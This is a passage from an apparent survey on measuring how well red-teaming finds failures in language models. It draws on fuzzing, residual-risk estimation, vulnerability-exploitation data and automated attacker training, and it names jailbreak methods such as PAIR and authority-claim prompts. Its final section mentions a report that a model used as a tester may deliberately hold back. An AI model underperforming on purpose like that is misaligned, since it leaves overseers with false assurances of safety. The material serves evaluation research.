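Testers can also exaggerate a clean result by counting every attempt as a separate trial. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each shaped by the one before, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A second trial requires a different operator who knows nothing about the first campaign. If the help desk's attackers had given up after 139 failures, the formula for independent tests would give an upper limit of about 2 percent, but that figure would be meaningless because the attempts formed a single trial. Even five separate campaigns that all failed would show only that the next one has less than about a 45 percent chance of success.

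Kaur considers it an open question whether adaptive attacks can find very rare failures with far fewer attempts than the formulas for fixed prompts require. If they can, exploit-seeking teams could support stronger claims about rare dangers than benchmarks can.

### Test prompts and ordinary traffic

A clean result on one set of inputs doesn't limit how often a model fails on another, because all the failures might be on inputs that testers almost never try but users send constantly. To apply the result to users' inputs, a developer must assume that they resemble the test inputs. Kaur checked this assumption by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M.

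On a measure based on shared words, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to real queries. A measure based on meaning gave almost the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so combining them would not represent ordinary use well.

This doesn't show that the benchmarks predict attacks poorly, because their designers meant them to resemble attacks and the public collection mostly contains ordinary use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and argues that building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks.

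### Estimating what explorers have not seen

An exploratory team usually finds some failures and wants to know what it has missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they catalogue the insects in a forest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts their methods to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program automatically generates huge numbers of inputs. Each input is treated as a captured insect, and its species is the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the code.

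Böhme's main tool is the Good-Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next test will show a new type of behaviour. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If an exploratory team makes 1,000 independent probes and sees five types of failure exactly once, the chance that the next probe will show a new type is about 5/1,000, or 0.5 percent, no matter how many types the team saw more than once.

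It works because of a near-coincidence between two sums. Let pᵢ be the probability that a probe shows type i. The next probe will show a type that n earlier probes missed with expected probability

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

The chance of seeing type i exactly once in n probes is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Adding this over all types and dividing by n gives

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

which is almost the same. The first sum is also the formula that Frankl and colleagues used for the failure probability left after operational testing. They needed to know every region's failure rate to calculate it, while the Good-Turing estimator needs only a count.

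The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* demonstrates the estimator on a simulated codebook. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new key was 40.1 percent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 percent used a key that had not appeared before.

The red team's 0.5 percent is less certain because it depends on a count of only five. Ordinary sampling error alone would make anything from about 0.2 to 1.2 percent plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the probabilities of the types, but for 1,000 samples it only places the estimate within about 16 percentage points of the truth, 95 percent of the time.

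A clean campaign has no failures to count, so Böhme counts all behaviours, including harmless ones. He ran a fuzzer on a widely used image-processing library. After twelve hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had caused no crashes, but 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. The chance of a new crash must be lower, since a crash would be a new behaviour and most new behaviours are harmless. Böhme uses the term "residual risk" for the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered bug. After another twelve hours, his upper estimate of this risk had fallen to about eight in ten million.

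Nobody has an equally obvious list of behaviours for a language model. But an exploratory team that records how the model behaves, and not just whether it fails, can at least attempt this calculation, unlike an exploit-seeking team that records only its successes.

The number of unseen types is harder to estimate. Böhme uses a formula from ecology that squares the number of types seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If the red team saw five types once and two types twice, this gives about six unseen types. On the image library, the formula implied a total of roughly 6,370 paths after twelve hours and 5,200 after a day. The one-day estimate was too low, since the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week.

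All these estimates depend on what counts as a type. Suppose the red team saw 40 failures in all. If it treats every different wording as a new type, all 40 are singletons and the estimate rises to 4 percent. If it lumps them together as "harmful", there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the Good-Turing method to machine learning more generally, treats the choice of categories as a key step and notes that finer categories capture more of what matters but leave fewer observations in each.

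*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI failures. It uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to group failures that the same fix would address, which is close to the definition of a failure region. It also calculates an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure that stays valid whenever the team decides to stop testing. Ordinary confidence limits do not, so a team that keeps checking them and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more often than the stated confidence allows.

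Even a correct estimate applies only to the mix of probes the team used, as does the leak rate in the help-desk table. Böhme likewise limits his claims to the inputs a fuzzer can generate.

### When testers learn as they go

The Good-Turing estimator assumes that the chance of seeing each type stays the same throughout. Most good testers violate this assumption. Suppose a red teamer has 900 random conversations and sees one failure type exactly once, then learns that long conversations work better and sees four new types, once each, in the next 100. The estimate over all 1,000 conversations is only 0.5 percent, but at the current pace the chance of seeing something new is nearer 4 percent.

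Many modern fuzzers learn in a similar way, by keeping any input that reaches new code and generating variations on it. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially underestimate the residual risk when a fuzzer learns. They called this error adaptive bias. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop a campaign that needed to run orders of magnitude longer.

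They proposed two corrections. The reset estimator counts singletons only among the inputs generated since the fuzzer last added to its collection. The mean-local estimator makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection and weights it by how often the fuzzer chooses that input to vary.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested both estimators on eight programs, with twenty 24-hour campaigns on each. The reset estimator was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program, which could give a tester false confidence. The mean-local estimator erred on the safe side but was typically about 70 times too high. Lee and Böhme's improved version reduced that to about 33 times.

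Lee and Böhme's improvement deals with a different problem, which also affects random testing: a single test may reveal many new behaviours at once. In one of their examples, the hundredth test enters a part of the program that no earlier test had reached, and the number of singletons jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by 100 tests gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 3 percent. With random testing, this cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. A red team could do the same by counting conversations, so that one in which the model leaks an address, invents a refund rule and insults the customer counts only once.

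Adaptive bias may shrink late in a campaign, when the fuzzer has little left to learn. Some researchers have suggested that it becomes negligible once the number of behaviours seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test this by running fuzzers with and without learning, and by using artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

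The mean-local estimator relies on a fuzzer's exact record of which input it varied and how often. Human red teamers have no such record of where each idea came from, so an exploit-seeking team probably can't reliably estimate what it missed. An exploratory team could avoid the problem by deciding in advance how to sample some of its probes and basing the estimate only on those.

### When attack success rates are comparable

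Developers often compare attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

The Microsoft researchers illustrate the first condition with a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for an established one. The established attack got one response to each harmful request. The new attack got 392 responses, using different model settings, and a program picked the most promising one. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from repetition alone.

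To test how much repetition can achieve, researchers sent plain harmful requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models 50 times each, using no jailbreak but a setting that made responses more random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 percent on the same model with about as many attempts, although the graders were not identical. Counting any success in many tries is appropriate when the concern is a persistent attacker, while counting single responses is appropriate for an ordinary user.

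Tests can fail the second condition because the "harmful" requests are not really harmful. In the same earlier study, ten prompts were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. The Microsoft researchers judged that complying would clearly break the rules for only one prompt. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable.

Grader errors can also create differences between models that don't exist. If a model's true failure rate is α, the grader catches a share h of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, then on average

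reported rate = hα + f(1 − α)

In the researchers' example, two models both fail half the time, and the grader is 80 percent accurate on each. On the first model, it catches 76 percent of failures and wrongly flags 16 percent of safe responses, so the reported failure rate is 46 percent. On the second, it catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent, so the reported rate is 60 percent. A reader would wrongly conclude the first model is safer.

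*What Counts as Attack Success?*, a November 2026 study, provides a real case of this. Eight graders scored the same responses. Human labels put the success rate at 4.2 percent for Llama 2 and 5.0 percent for Llama 3, too close to tell apart. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4 and 1.9 percent, which makes Llama 3 look safer. It had missed many of Llama 3's fake news articles and reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5 and 7.7 percent, which makes Llama 3 look more dangerous. It had flagged refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

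Some graders also define harm differently. Searching for refusal phrases tests whether the model complied, while other graders check whether the text could hurt anyone. An obviously absurd fake news story would count as a successful attack under the first test but not the second. The cutoff on a rating scale also changes the success rate. When a language model rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 percent counting scores of 3 and above, and 1.3 percent counting only 5s.

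Few researchers explain what they mean by harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that the study reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the decision to the grader. The study also found that large differences between attacks remain when the grader changes. All eight graders ranked an attack that disables a model's refusals far above one that adds a string of characters to the prompt, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The study is limited because one person supplied all the human labels and both models are old.

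Grader errors matter most when the number of failures found is very small, as with a clean result or a single exploit. If a grader misses failures as often as the HarmBench classifier, which overlooked 21 of 48, a clean result on 520 prompts gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 percent instead of 0.57 percent. The human labeller agreed with only 13 of the 58 flags from OpenAI's moderation tool, so a single flagged response proves little until someone has read it.

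## What software security has measured

Security researchers can check some of this theory against data. They have run several search methods on the same program and compared the results, and companies and governments record which published flaws attackers later used.

### Four methods on one medical records system

OpenMRS is an open-source medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) searched it for security flaws in four ways. For systematic manual testing, they worked through 131 test cases based on a published list of security requirements. For exploratory manual testing, 62 students looked for flaws, making up each test as they went. Two automated "dynamic" tools sent inputs to the running program, and two "static" tools scanned its source code for risky patterns.

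| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other method | Average flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated dynamic | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The hourly rates come from a separate exercise in which student teams tried each method on part of the system and reported their own hours.

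Static analysis found by far the most flaws, but more than four in five were minor. Exploratory testing found slightly more of the severe ones, but only because the researchers downgraded 233 flaws that the static tools had rated as high severity. These were all of one kind, which might let a malicious website send requests in a logged-in user's name. The researchers downgraded them partly because OpenMRS had no general protection against such requests anyway and a dynamic tool had rated a similar flaw as low. If they had kept the static tools' rating, static analysis would have led by 375 severe flaws to 165. They did not downgrade 100 exploratory finds of another kind, because students had found them quickly and an attacker presumably could too.

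Only about 30 of the 1,033 flaws were found by more than one method, and static analysis found just one that another method also found.

In this line of research, "exploratory" means unscripted. The students were looking for vulnerabilities, and the study measured their success by how many they found, so their work was closer to exploit-seeking red teaming than to mapping a model's behaviour. Of the 165 severe vulnerabilities they found, 119 were injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's input as code or commands. The scripted tests were closer to mapping. They found only 37 flaws, but these included at least one in every category the study could test from a widely used list of the ten main risks to web applications, and no other method covered as many of those categories.

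### Earlier studies that ranked the methods differently

Elder and colleagues were repeating work by Austin and Williams, who compared the same four methods on two medical records systems in 2011. Austin and colleagues (2013) added a third system in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*. They found that systematic manual testing beat exploratory testing. Exploratory testers averaged 0.40 flaws an hour on one system and 0.07 on another, and found none on the third. The automated dynamic tool was fastest, at 71 and 22 flaws an hour on the two systems where it would run. In Elder and colleagues' study, dynamic tools were the slowest method and exploratory testing was the fastest.

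Much of the reversal may come from how the researchers counted flaws. The dynamic tools in the later study raised 787 valid alerts, but these came from 23 separate flaws, about 34 alerts for each. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers counted every alert as a flaw, but they can't confirm it because the earlier papers don't give their counting rules.

The testers also differed between studies. In the earlier studies, six testers spent a combined 30 hours exploring one system, and a single tester spent 14 or 15 hours on each of the others. The later study had ten times as many explorers, and they found an average of 2.85 flaws each, compared with at most 1.33 in the earlier studies. Skill with a tool mattered even more. The researchers estimated that they found 18 to 32 flaws an hour with the static tools, while the students found 1.17. If the researchers had timed only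 themselves, they might well have concluded that static analysis was the most efficient method.

The rankings are therefore fragile, but both sets of studies found that no single method is enough. *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (Finifter and Wagner, 2011) reached a similar conclusion from nine versions of the same web application, each written by a different professional team. One reviewer who read the source code found more flaws than an automated attack tool, but the two approaches complemented each other.

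Even several tools used together can miss whole categories of flaws. Qadir and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of approaches & tools for effective security testing*, ran nine free tools on 75 real web applications. Together, the tools found nothing in one of the ten categories on the list of main risks and nothing in eight of the 25 categories on a second standard list. Some of the applications may have had no such flaws, but it is hard to believe that all 75 were free of them. A developer would therefore learn very little from a clean result in those categories, even after running all nine tools.

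### Whether coverage predicts bugs

Exploratory red teams judge their progress partly by coverage, so it matters whether higher coverage leads them to find more failures. The best evidence comes from fuzzing, which tests software with automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer's coverage is usually the number of branches it has exercised, where a branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point.

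A fuzzer has to run faulty code to find the bug in it, but many inputs run that code without triggering the bug. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) argues that there is no fundamental reason why higher code coverage should mean finding more bugs, and recommends judging fuzzers mainly by the bugs they find.

*On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman, 2022) compared coverage with bugs found for ten fuzzers on 24 programs. Each fuzzer ran on each program 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of computing time in total. Coverage and bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91. This figure is not decisive, because the researchers calculated it over the course of each run, and neither total can fall during a run.

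Someone choosing a fuzzer needs to know whether the one with the best coverage also finds the most bugs. To answer this, the researchers ranked the fuzzers by each measure and compared the rankings with Spearman's formula,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)],

where n is the number of fuzzers and dᵢ is the difference between fuzzer i's two ranks. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and opposite ones score −1. If four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 4, 3 by bugs, ρ is 0.6. The real rankings agreed less than that, with a score of 0.50. When two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the measures still favoured different fuzzers on 10 to 20 percent of programs.

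Coverage also levels off long before fuzzers stop finding bugs. The fuzzers reached most of their final branch coverage in the first 15 minutes. In an earlier study that Böhme and colleagues cite, more than half of the bugs were found in the last two thirds of the campaign, while coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent. An exploratory red team that stops once it has tried every condition on its list could miss many failures for the same reason.

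*In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the bug counts partly caused the weak agreement. The team repeatedly split the test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and compared the rankings. They used the 2022 data, from Google's FuzzBench platform, and ran new campaigns on Magma, a set of programs with 138 known bugs put back in.

| Ranking on one half, compared with ranking on the other | FuzzBench | Magma |
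|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one half of the programs predicted its bug ranking on the other half better than its bug count did. On Magma, a benchmark designed to compare fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bug count predicted the ranking about equally well. Madadi and colleagues suspect the results differ because FuzzBench relies on naturally occurring bugs, which are sparser. A fuzzer may do very well on one program and badly on another, so its rank depends heavily on which programs are in which half. With one program in each group, the FuzzBench bug rankings had an agreement of 0.07, which is close to random.

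Other researchers have seen similar instability. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) reports that fuzzers' bug counts varied across 30 repetitions of the same campaign, and *Fuzzing* (2022) shows that properties of the test programs can change which fuzzer ranks highest.

Coverage therefore seems useful for comparing search methods, especially when failures are rare, but unreliable for judging when a search is complete. The residual-risk estimators from ecology are better suited to that.

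### How many published flaws attackers use

A publicly reported software flaw normally gets a CVE number, a shared identifier for that flaw. Several organisations keep lists of flaws that have been used in real attacks, so researchers can compare the flaws testers found with the ones attackers used.

Attackers use very few published software flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which the security company VulnCheck first recorded real attacks in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4 percent of the flaws published in the same months, down from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023. The ratio is only a rough guide to the chance that any one flaw will be attacked, because some of the 495 were published earlier and attackers will exploit some of the new ones later.

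*Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 1,484 flaws on its list of those known to be exploited at the end of 2025, less than 0.75 percent of all published flaws. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) puts the exploited share higher, at 5 to 7 percent.

Differences in what the lists include may explain some of the gap. According to runZero's *KEVology*, CISA adds a flaw only if it or a trusted source has observed an attack and the flaw matters to the civilian side of the US government. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and in early 2026 it saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list. Nobody sees every attack, so all of these counts are probably too low.

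Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of the flaws attackers use never appear in more than 0.02 percent of organisations, while fewer than 5 percent appear in more than 10 percent of organisations. This distribution resembles the theorists' example of one large failure region among many tiny ones, although here attackers decide which flaws affect many organisations.

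The number of published software flaws has recently risen sharply, partly because AI models now find them. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (October 2026) cites figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that published flaws rose 105 percent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose only 37 percent. Microsoft issued 975 security advisories in September, and attackers had exploited three of the flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes part of the rise to cleared backlogs and to open-source projects that are only now receiving sustained scrutiny.

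Garrity looked separately at 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, almost the same as the overall ratio. The figure is early because many of the flaws were only months old. It also conflicts somewhat with Google researchers' finding that half of AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code on someone else's machine (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

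Woollacott (2026) reported in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that Google also found that exploitation had grown by almost 100 percent. VulnCheck saw much less growth, with about 200 flaws attacked within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. By either account, attackers still do not exploit the great majority of published flaws.

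### What a public exploit adds

Companies can't fix every flaw at once, so it would help them to know whether attackers are more likely to use the ones with published exploits.

Many companies use CVSS, a severity score based on expert judgement, to decide which software flaws to fix first. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) cites research by Allodi and Massacci, who found that the basic CVSS score on its own is a very poor indicator of whether attackers will use a flaw.

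*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, by Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), introduced a statistical alternative. The first version estimated the probability that attackers would use a flaw within twelve months of its publication. The current version updates every flaw's probability daily and covers the next 30 days. Its inputs include the flaw's age, the software's maker, online mentions and whether exploit code is public, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do or account for a particular company's defences.

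Published exploit code is thus one of several signs that a vulnerability may be attacked, and not a strong one on its own. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) reports another finding by Allodi and Massacci, that a proof of concept in ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits, is not a good indicator of real attacks.

VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploit code for 10,480 flaws that received their CVE numbers in 2025. During that year it added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, and 47.7 percent of them, or about 420, had 2025 numbers. If all 420 had exploit code, attackers used about 4 percent of the 10,480. The share may be lower, because some of the 420 may not have had exploit code, and it will rise as attackers use more of these flaws in later years.

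CIO Dive reported that attackers exploited under 1 percent of all flaws. Exploit code could therefore make an attack several times more likely and still go unused in most cases. It is probably also becoming a weaker sign that a flaw will be attacked, because AI models wrote much of the new exploit code and a good deal of it does not work. For that reason, it seems sensible that some bug bounties require a demonstrated, repeatable exploit.

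The lack of a public exploit is weak evidence that attackers can't exploit a flaw. About a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the criminals evidently had their own. One reason some flaws have no public exploit code, according to *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), is that researchers sometimes withhold it to prevent abuse.

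It is also hard to tell whether the attacks or the public exploit code came first. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). But *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined serious flaws on CISA's list that had public exploits, and found that the exploit appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. The comparison is loose because the two sources cover different sets of flaws. Still, some researchers probably publish exploits for a flaw because attackers are already using it, and in those cases the attacks led to the exploit code.

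Disclosing a flaw can greatly increase attacks on it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The worked example in the section on testing theory assumed that attackers would multiply the failure rate of small regions by a thousand, which is not far-fetched given this increase.

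Publication helps defenders too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* also looked at 33 flaws that had both a public exploit written in Python and a published rule for detecting attacks. The exploit came out a median of 22 days before the rule, so defenders could have used it to write a rule sooner.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws that are found, partly because many companies install fixes before attackers arrive. Attackers would have used some of the other flaws heavily if nobody had fixed them, so the small share does not show that finding the rest was a waste. It also means that the records understate how well a found exploit would have predicted an attack if there had been no patches.

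### Finding the same flaw twice

Fixing a flaw stops a future attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found it or learned of it from someone else. If two skilled teams nearly always find the same flaws, a developer's own red team can remove most of the flaws attackers would use, but if they rarely do, attackers will mostly use flaws the red team never saw.

The OpenMRS study gives some idea of how often different searches find the same flaws. Other methods also found 26 of the 37 flaws from systematic testing (70 percent), but only 28 of the 185 from exploratory testing (15 percent). Part of this difference is due to size, since a large search is likely to repeat much of what a small one found, but not the reverse. A rediscovery rate therefore depends on the two searches being compared as much as on the flaws.

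Overlap also depends on how similar the searchers are. The dynamic and manual methods all attacked the running program, and at least two of them found about 14 percent of their combined flaws. Static analysis worked from the source code and shared one flaw in 823 with the other methods. The ten fuzzers in the 2022 study were much more alike. They started from the same sample files and produced 341,595 bug reports, which Böhme and colleagues reduced to 235 distinct bugs, or about 1,450 reports per bug. Many of the duplicates came from fuzzers hitting bugs they had already found, so they don't measure independent discovery, but they show how much effort similar searches can spend finding the same bugs again.

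Attackers often find a flaw before it is made public. According to Garrity, 23 percent of the flaws newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 had been attacked by the day they were published. This isn't a rediscovery rate, because defenders often learn of a flaw by noticing the attack. The Bilge and Dumitras study gives better evidence about rediscovery. Attackers used its 18 flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and used one for 30 months. Until then, defenders either hadn't found the flaws or hadn't disclosed them.

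AI red teams may overlap more than human hackers do, because many use the same attack methods and the same few models to write their attacks. If real attackers use those tools too, an automated campaign would be good at finding what they will find, but much less help against attackers with unusual methods.

### What carries over to AI models

Some of these lessons should apply to language models with little change. Different search methods find different failures, so running a second kind of test is probably more useful than doing twice as much of the first. Counts of findings mean little without the rules used to count them. Attackers will probably ignore most of the exploits red teams report and use a few heavily.

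The fuzzing results need more care when applied to red teaming. A tool can count the branches in a program, but people choose the conditions on an exploratory red team's list, so two teams could both report 90 percent coverage after testing quite different things. To test whether coverage is a useful guide, a developer could borrow the split-half method, ranking several red-teaming methods on half of a group of models, once by coverage and once by failures found, and then checking which ranking better predicts the failures found on the other half. Bug rankings on a single program are close to random, which should worry anyone who compares red-teaming methods by the number of jailbreaks each finds on a single model.

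Model outputs vary between runs, which makes these comparisons even noisier and makes it harder to distinguish flaws that attackers can exploit from those they can't. A software exploit usually either works on a given version of a program or doesn't, so a list of exploited flaws can use yes-or-no entries. On such a list, a prompt that succeeds once in twelve attempts and one that succeeds seventeen times in twenty would both count as "yes", although an attacker would much prefer the second. A useful record of attacks on models would therefore need to include success rates.

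Patching also works differently for models. A good software patch removes the flaw from every machine that installs it, so the main question afterwards is usually who has installed it, and attackers look for machines whose owners haven't. A company that runs its own model can change it for all users at once, so slow installation is much less of a problem, except for models that people have downloaded. But fixes to models are often partial, so the main question is how much of the failure region the fix removed. A developer can answer that only by testing around the exploit, which is exploratory work.

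The exploitation records also leave out AI failures that happen without an attacker. The US National Vulnerability Database defines a vulnerability as a weakness that causes harm "when exploited", so its entries cover only weaknesses that an attacker could use. The telephone company's help desk can invent a refund rule or turn away an honest customer with no attacker involved. These failures don't depend on anyone discovering a flaw, publishing an exploit or deciding that an attack is worth the trouble. They happen as often as customers ask the questions that trigger them, so the low share of software flaws that attackers use is no reason to expect them to be rare.

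## Experiments that change what an automated red team is rewarded for

The people and tools that searched OpenMRS differed in both skill and method, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results came from what they were looking for. Automated red teams allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can reward the same attacking model for success alone in one run and for success plus variety in another, then compare what it finds.

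### Why reward for success alone narrows the search

Many automated red teams train the attacking model with reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt, the target responds, a grader scores the response, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that this process doesn't reward the attacker for finding different prompts that work. Once it has a few, repeating them scores as well as finding new ones, so training reinforces them until the attacker writes little else.

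They added two bonuses to the reward:

reward = harm − β × (distance from ordinary text) + randomness bonus + novelty bonus

The β term, already standard, keeps the attacker from writing gibberish. The novelty bonus is larger when a prompt shares few word sequences with earlier prompts and when its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, is far from theirs. When the task was to continue film reviews, the attacker with the bonuses drew about as many toxic responses as one rewarded for success alone, and its prompts were more varied. On instruction-following tasks, it drew more toxic responses and its prompts were again more varied. However, Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and embeddings, which the bonuses also rewarded, so some of the gain in variety came from training the attacker on the measures used to evaluate it.

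Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the narrowing step by step. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and an attack earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training then gave each attack a weight of

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r is its reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The weights are the same whether the four successes are near copies or completely different.

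Tava ran three versions for 24 rounds each, and measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request.

| Version | Variety left after 24 rounds | Successful attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target also keeps learning | 55% | 4% → 84% |
| Target stays fixed | 52% | 4% → 67% |
| Attacker learns at half speed | 71% | 4% → 53% |

By the last few rounds of the first version, more than 80 percent of the attacks opened with the same four words. From the first round, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, so rewarding success pushed the attacker towards a narrow group of attacks. All three versions lost variety, but Tava ran each only once, so the differences between them are uncertain.

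Another remedy, besides changing the reward, is to change the attacker's opponents. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found that attackers trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training against many defenders, especially ones robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's particular weakness. Attacks found against each of nine models did not always work on the other eight. That suggests real variety, although the team judged the variety of the finished system by reading its attacks and did not quantify it.

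### Keeping the best attack of each type

Quality-diversity search builds variety into the procedure. The researcher divides possible attacks into a grid of types. The program picks an attack from the grid, alters it, tries it on the target, and works out which cell the new version belongs in. If that cell is empty or holds an attack with a lower score, the program puts the new attack there. A weak attack can therefore stay in the grid because it is the best of its type, and the program may later turn it into a strong one.

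The finished grid looks like the help-desk explorers' table, but each cell holds the worst response the program could provoke instead of a failure rate. In effect, the program runs a small exploit-seeking campaign in every cell.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) used such a grid to train attackers in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. One axis was the risk category, such as violent crime, and the other was the attack style, such as role play or slang. In training, each attacker was assigned a cell and rewarded with the product of three probabilities: that the response was unsafe, that it fell in the assigned category, and that the prompt used the assigned style. With all three at 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If only the style probability falls to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.08, so repeating one style in every cell earns little reward. Wang and colleagues also trained several attackers at once and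 gave each its own share of the styles.

Their method covered 19.33 percent more of the grid than the best earlier methods, and its total score across cells was 22.13 percent higher. The target models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters. As in the 2024 study, the researchers trained the attackers for the same variety they later measured.

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Manifold of Failure* to map where models fail, rather than to train attackers. They sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells, with 25 levels for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and 25 for how much authority the writer claims. They used 15,000 queries on each target model. Two judge models scored the responses from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the overall score. A cell counted as a failure if its score was above 0.5.

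| Target | Cells filled | Failing cells | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The search filled the most cells on GPT-5-Mini and found no failures there, which is the result a successful exploratory campaign should produce against a robust model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers also tried PAIR, an established attack in which a model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. PAIR filled 395 cells, far more than the grid search, but only 73 of them were failures, half as many as the grid search found. So, as with code coverage in fuzzing, reaching more of the space doesn't guarantee finding more failures.

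GPT-5-Mini's result of zero failures may partly reflect how the judges used the scale, because every method tried on it peaked at exactly 0.50, the cutoff. The comparison with other attacks also contains an error, since it lists one method as filling 45 cells on Llama-3-8B but having 173 failing ones. More generally, a model used as a tester may hold back, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra, which weakens any finding of no failures by an automated red team.

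### How much depends on luck

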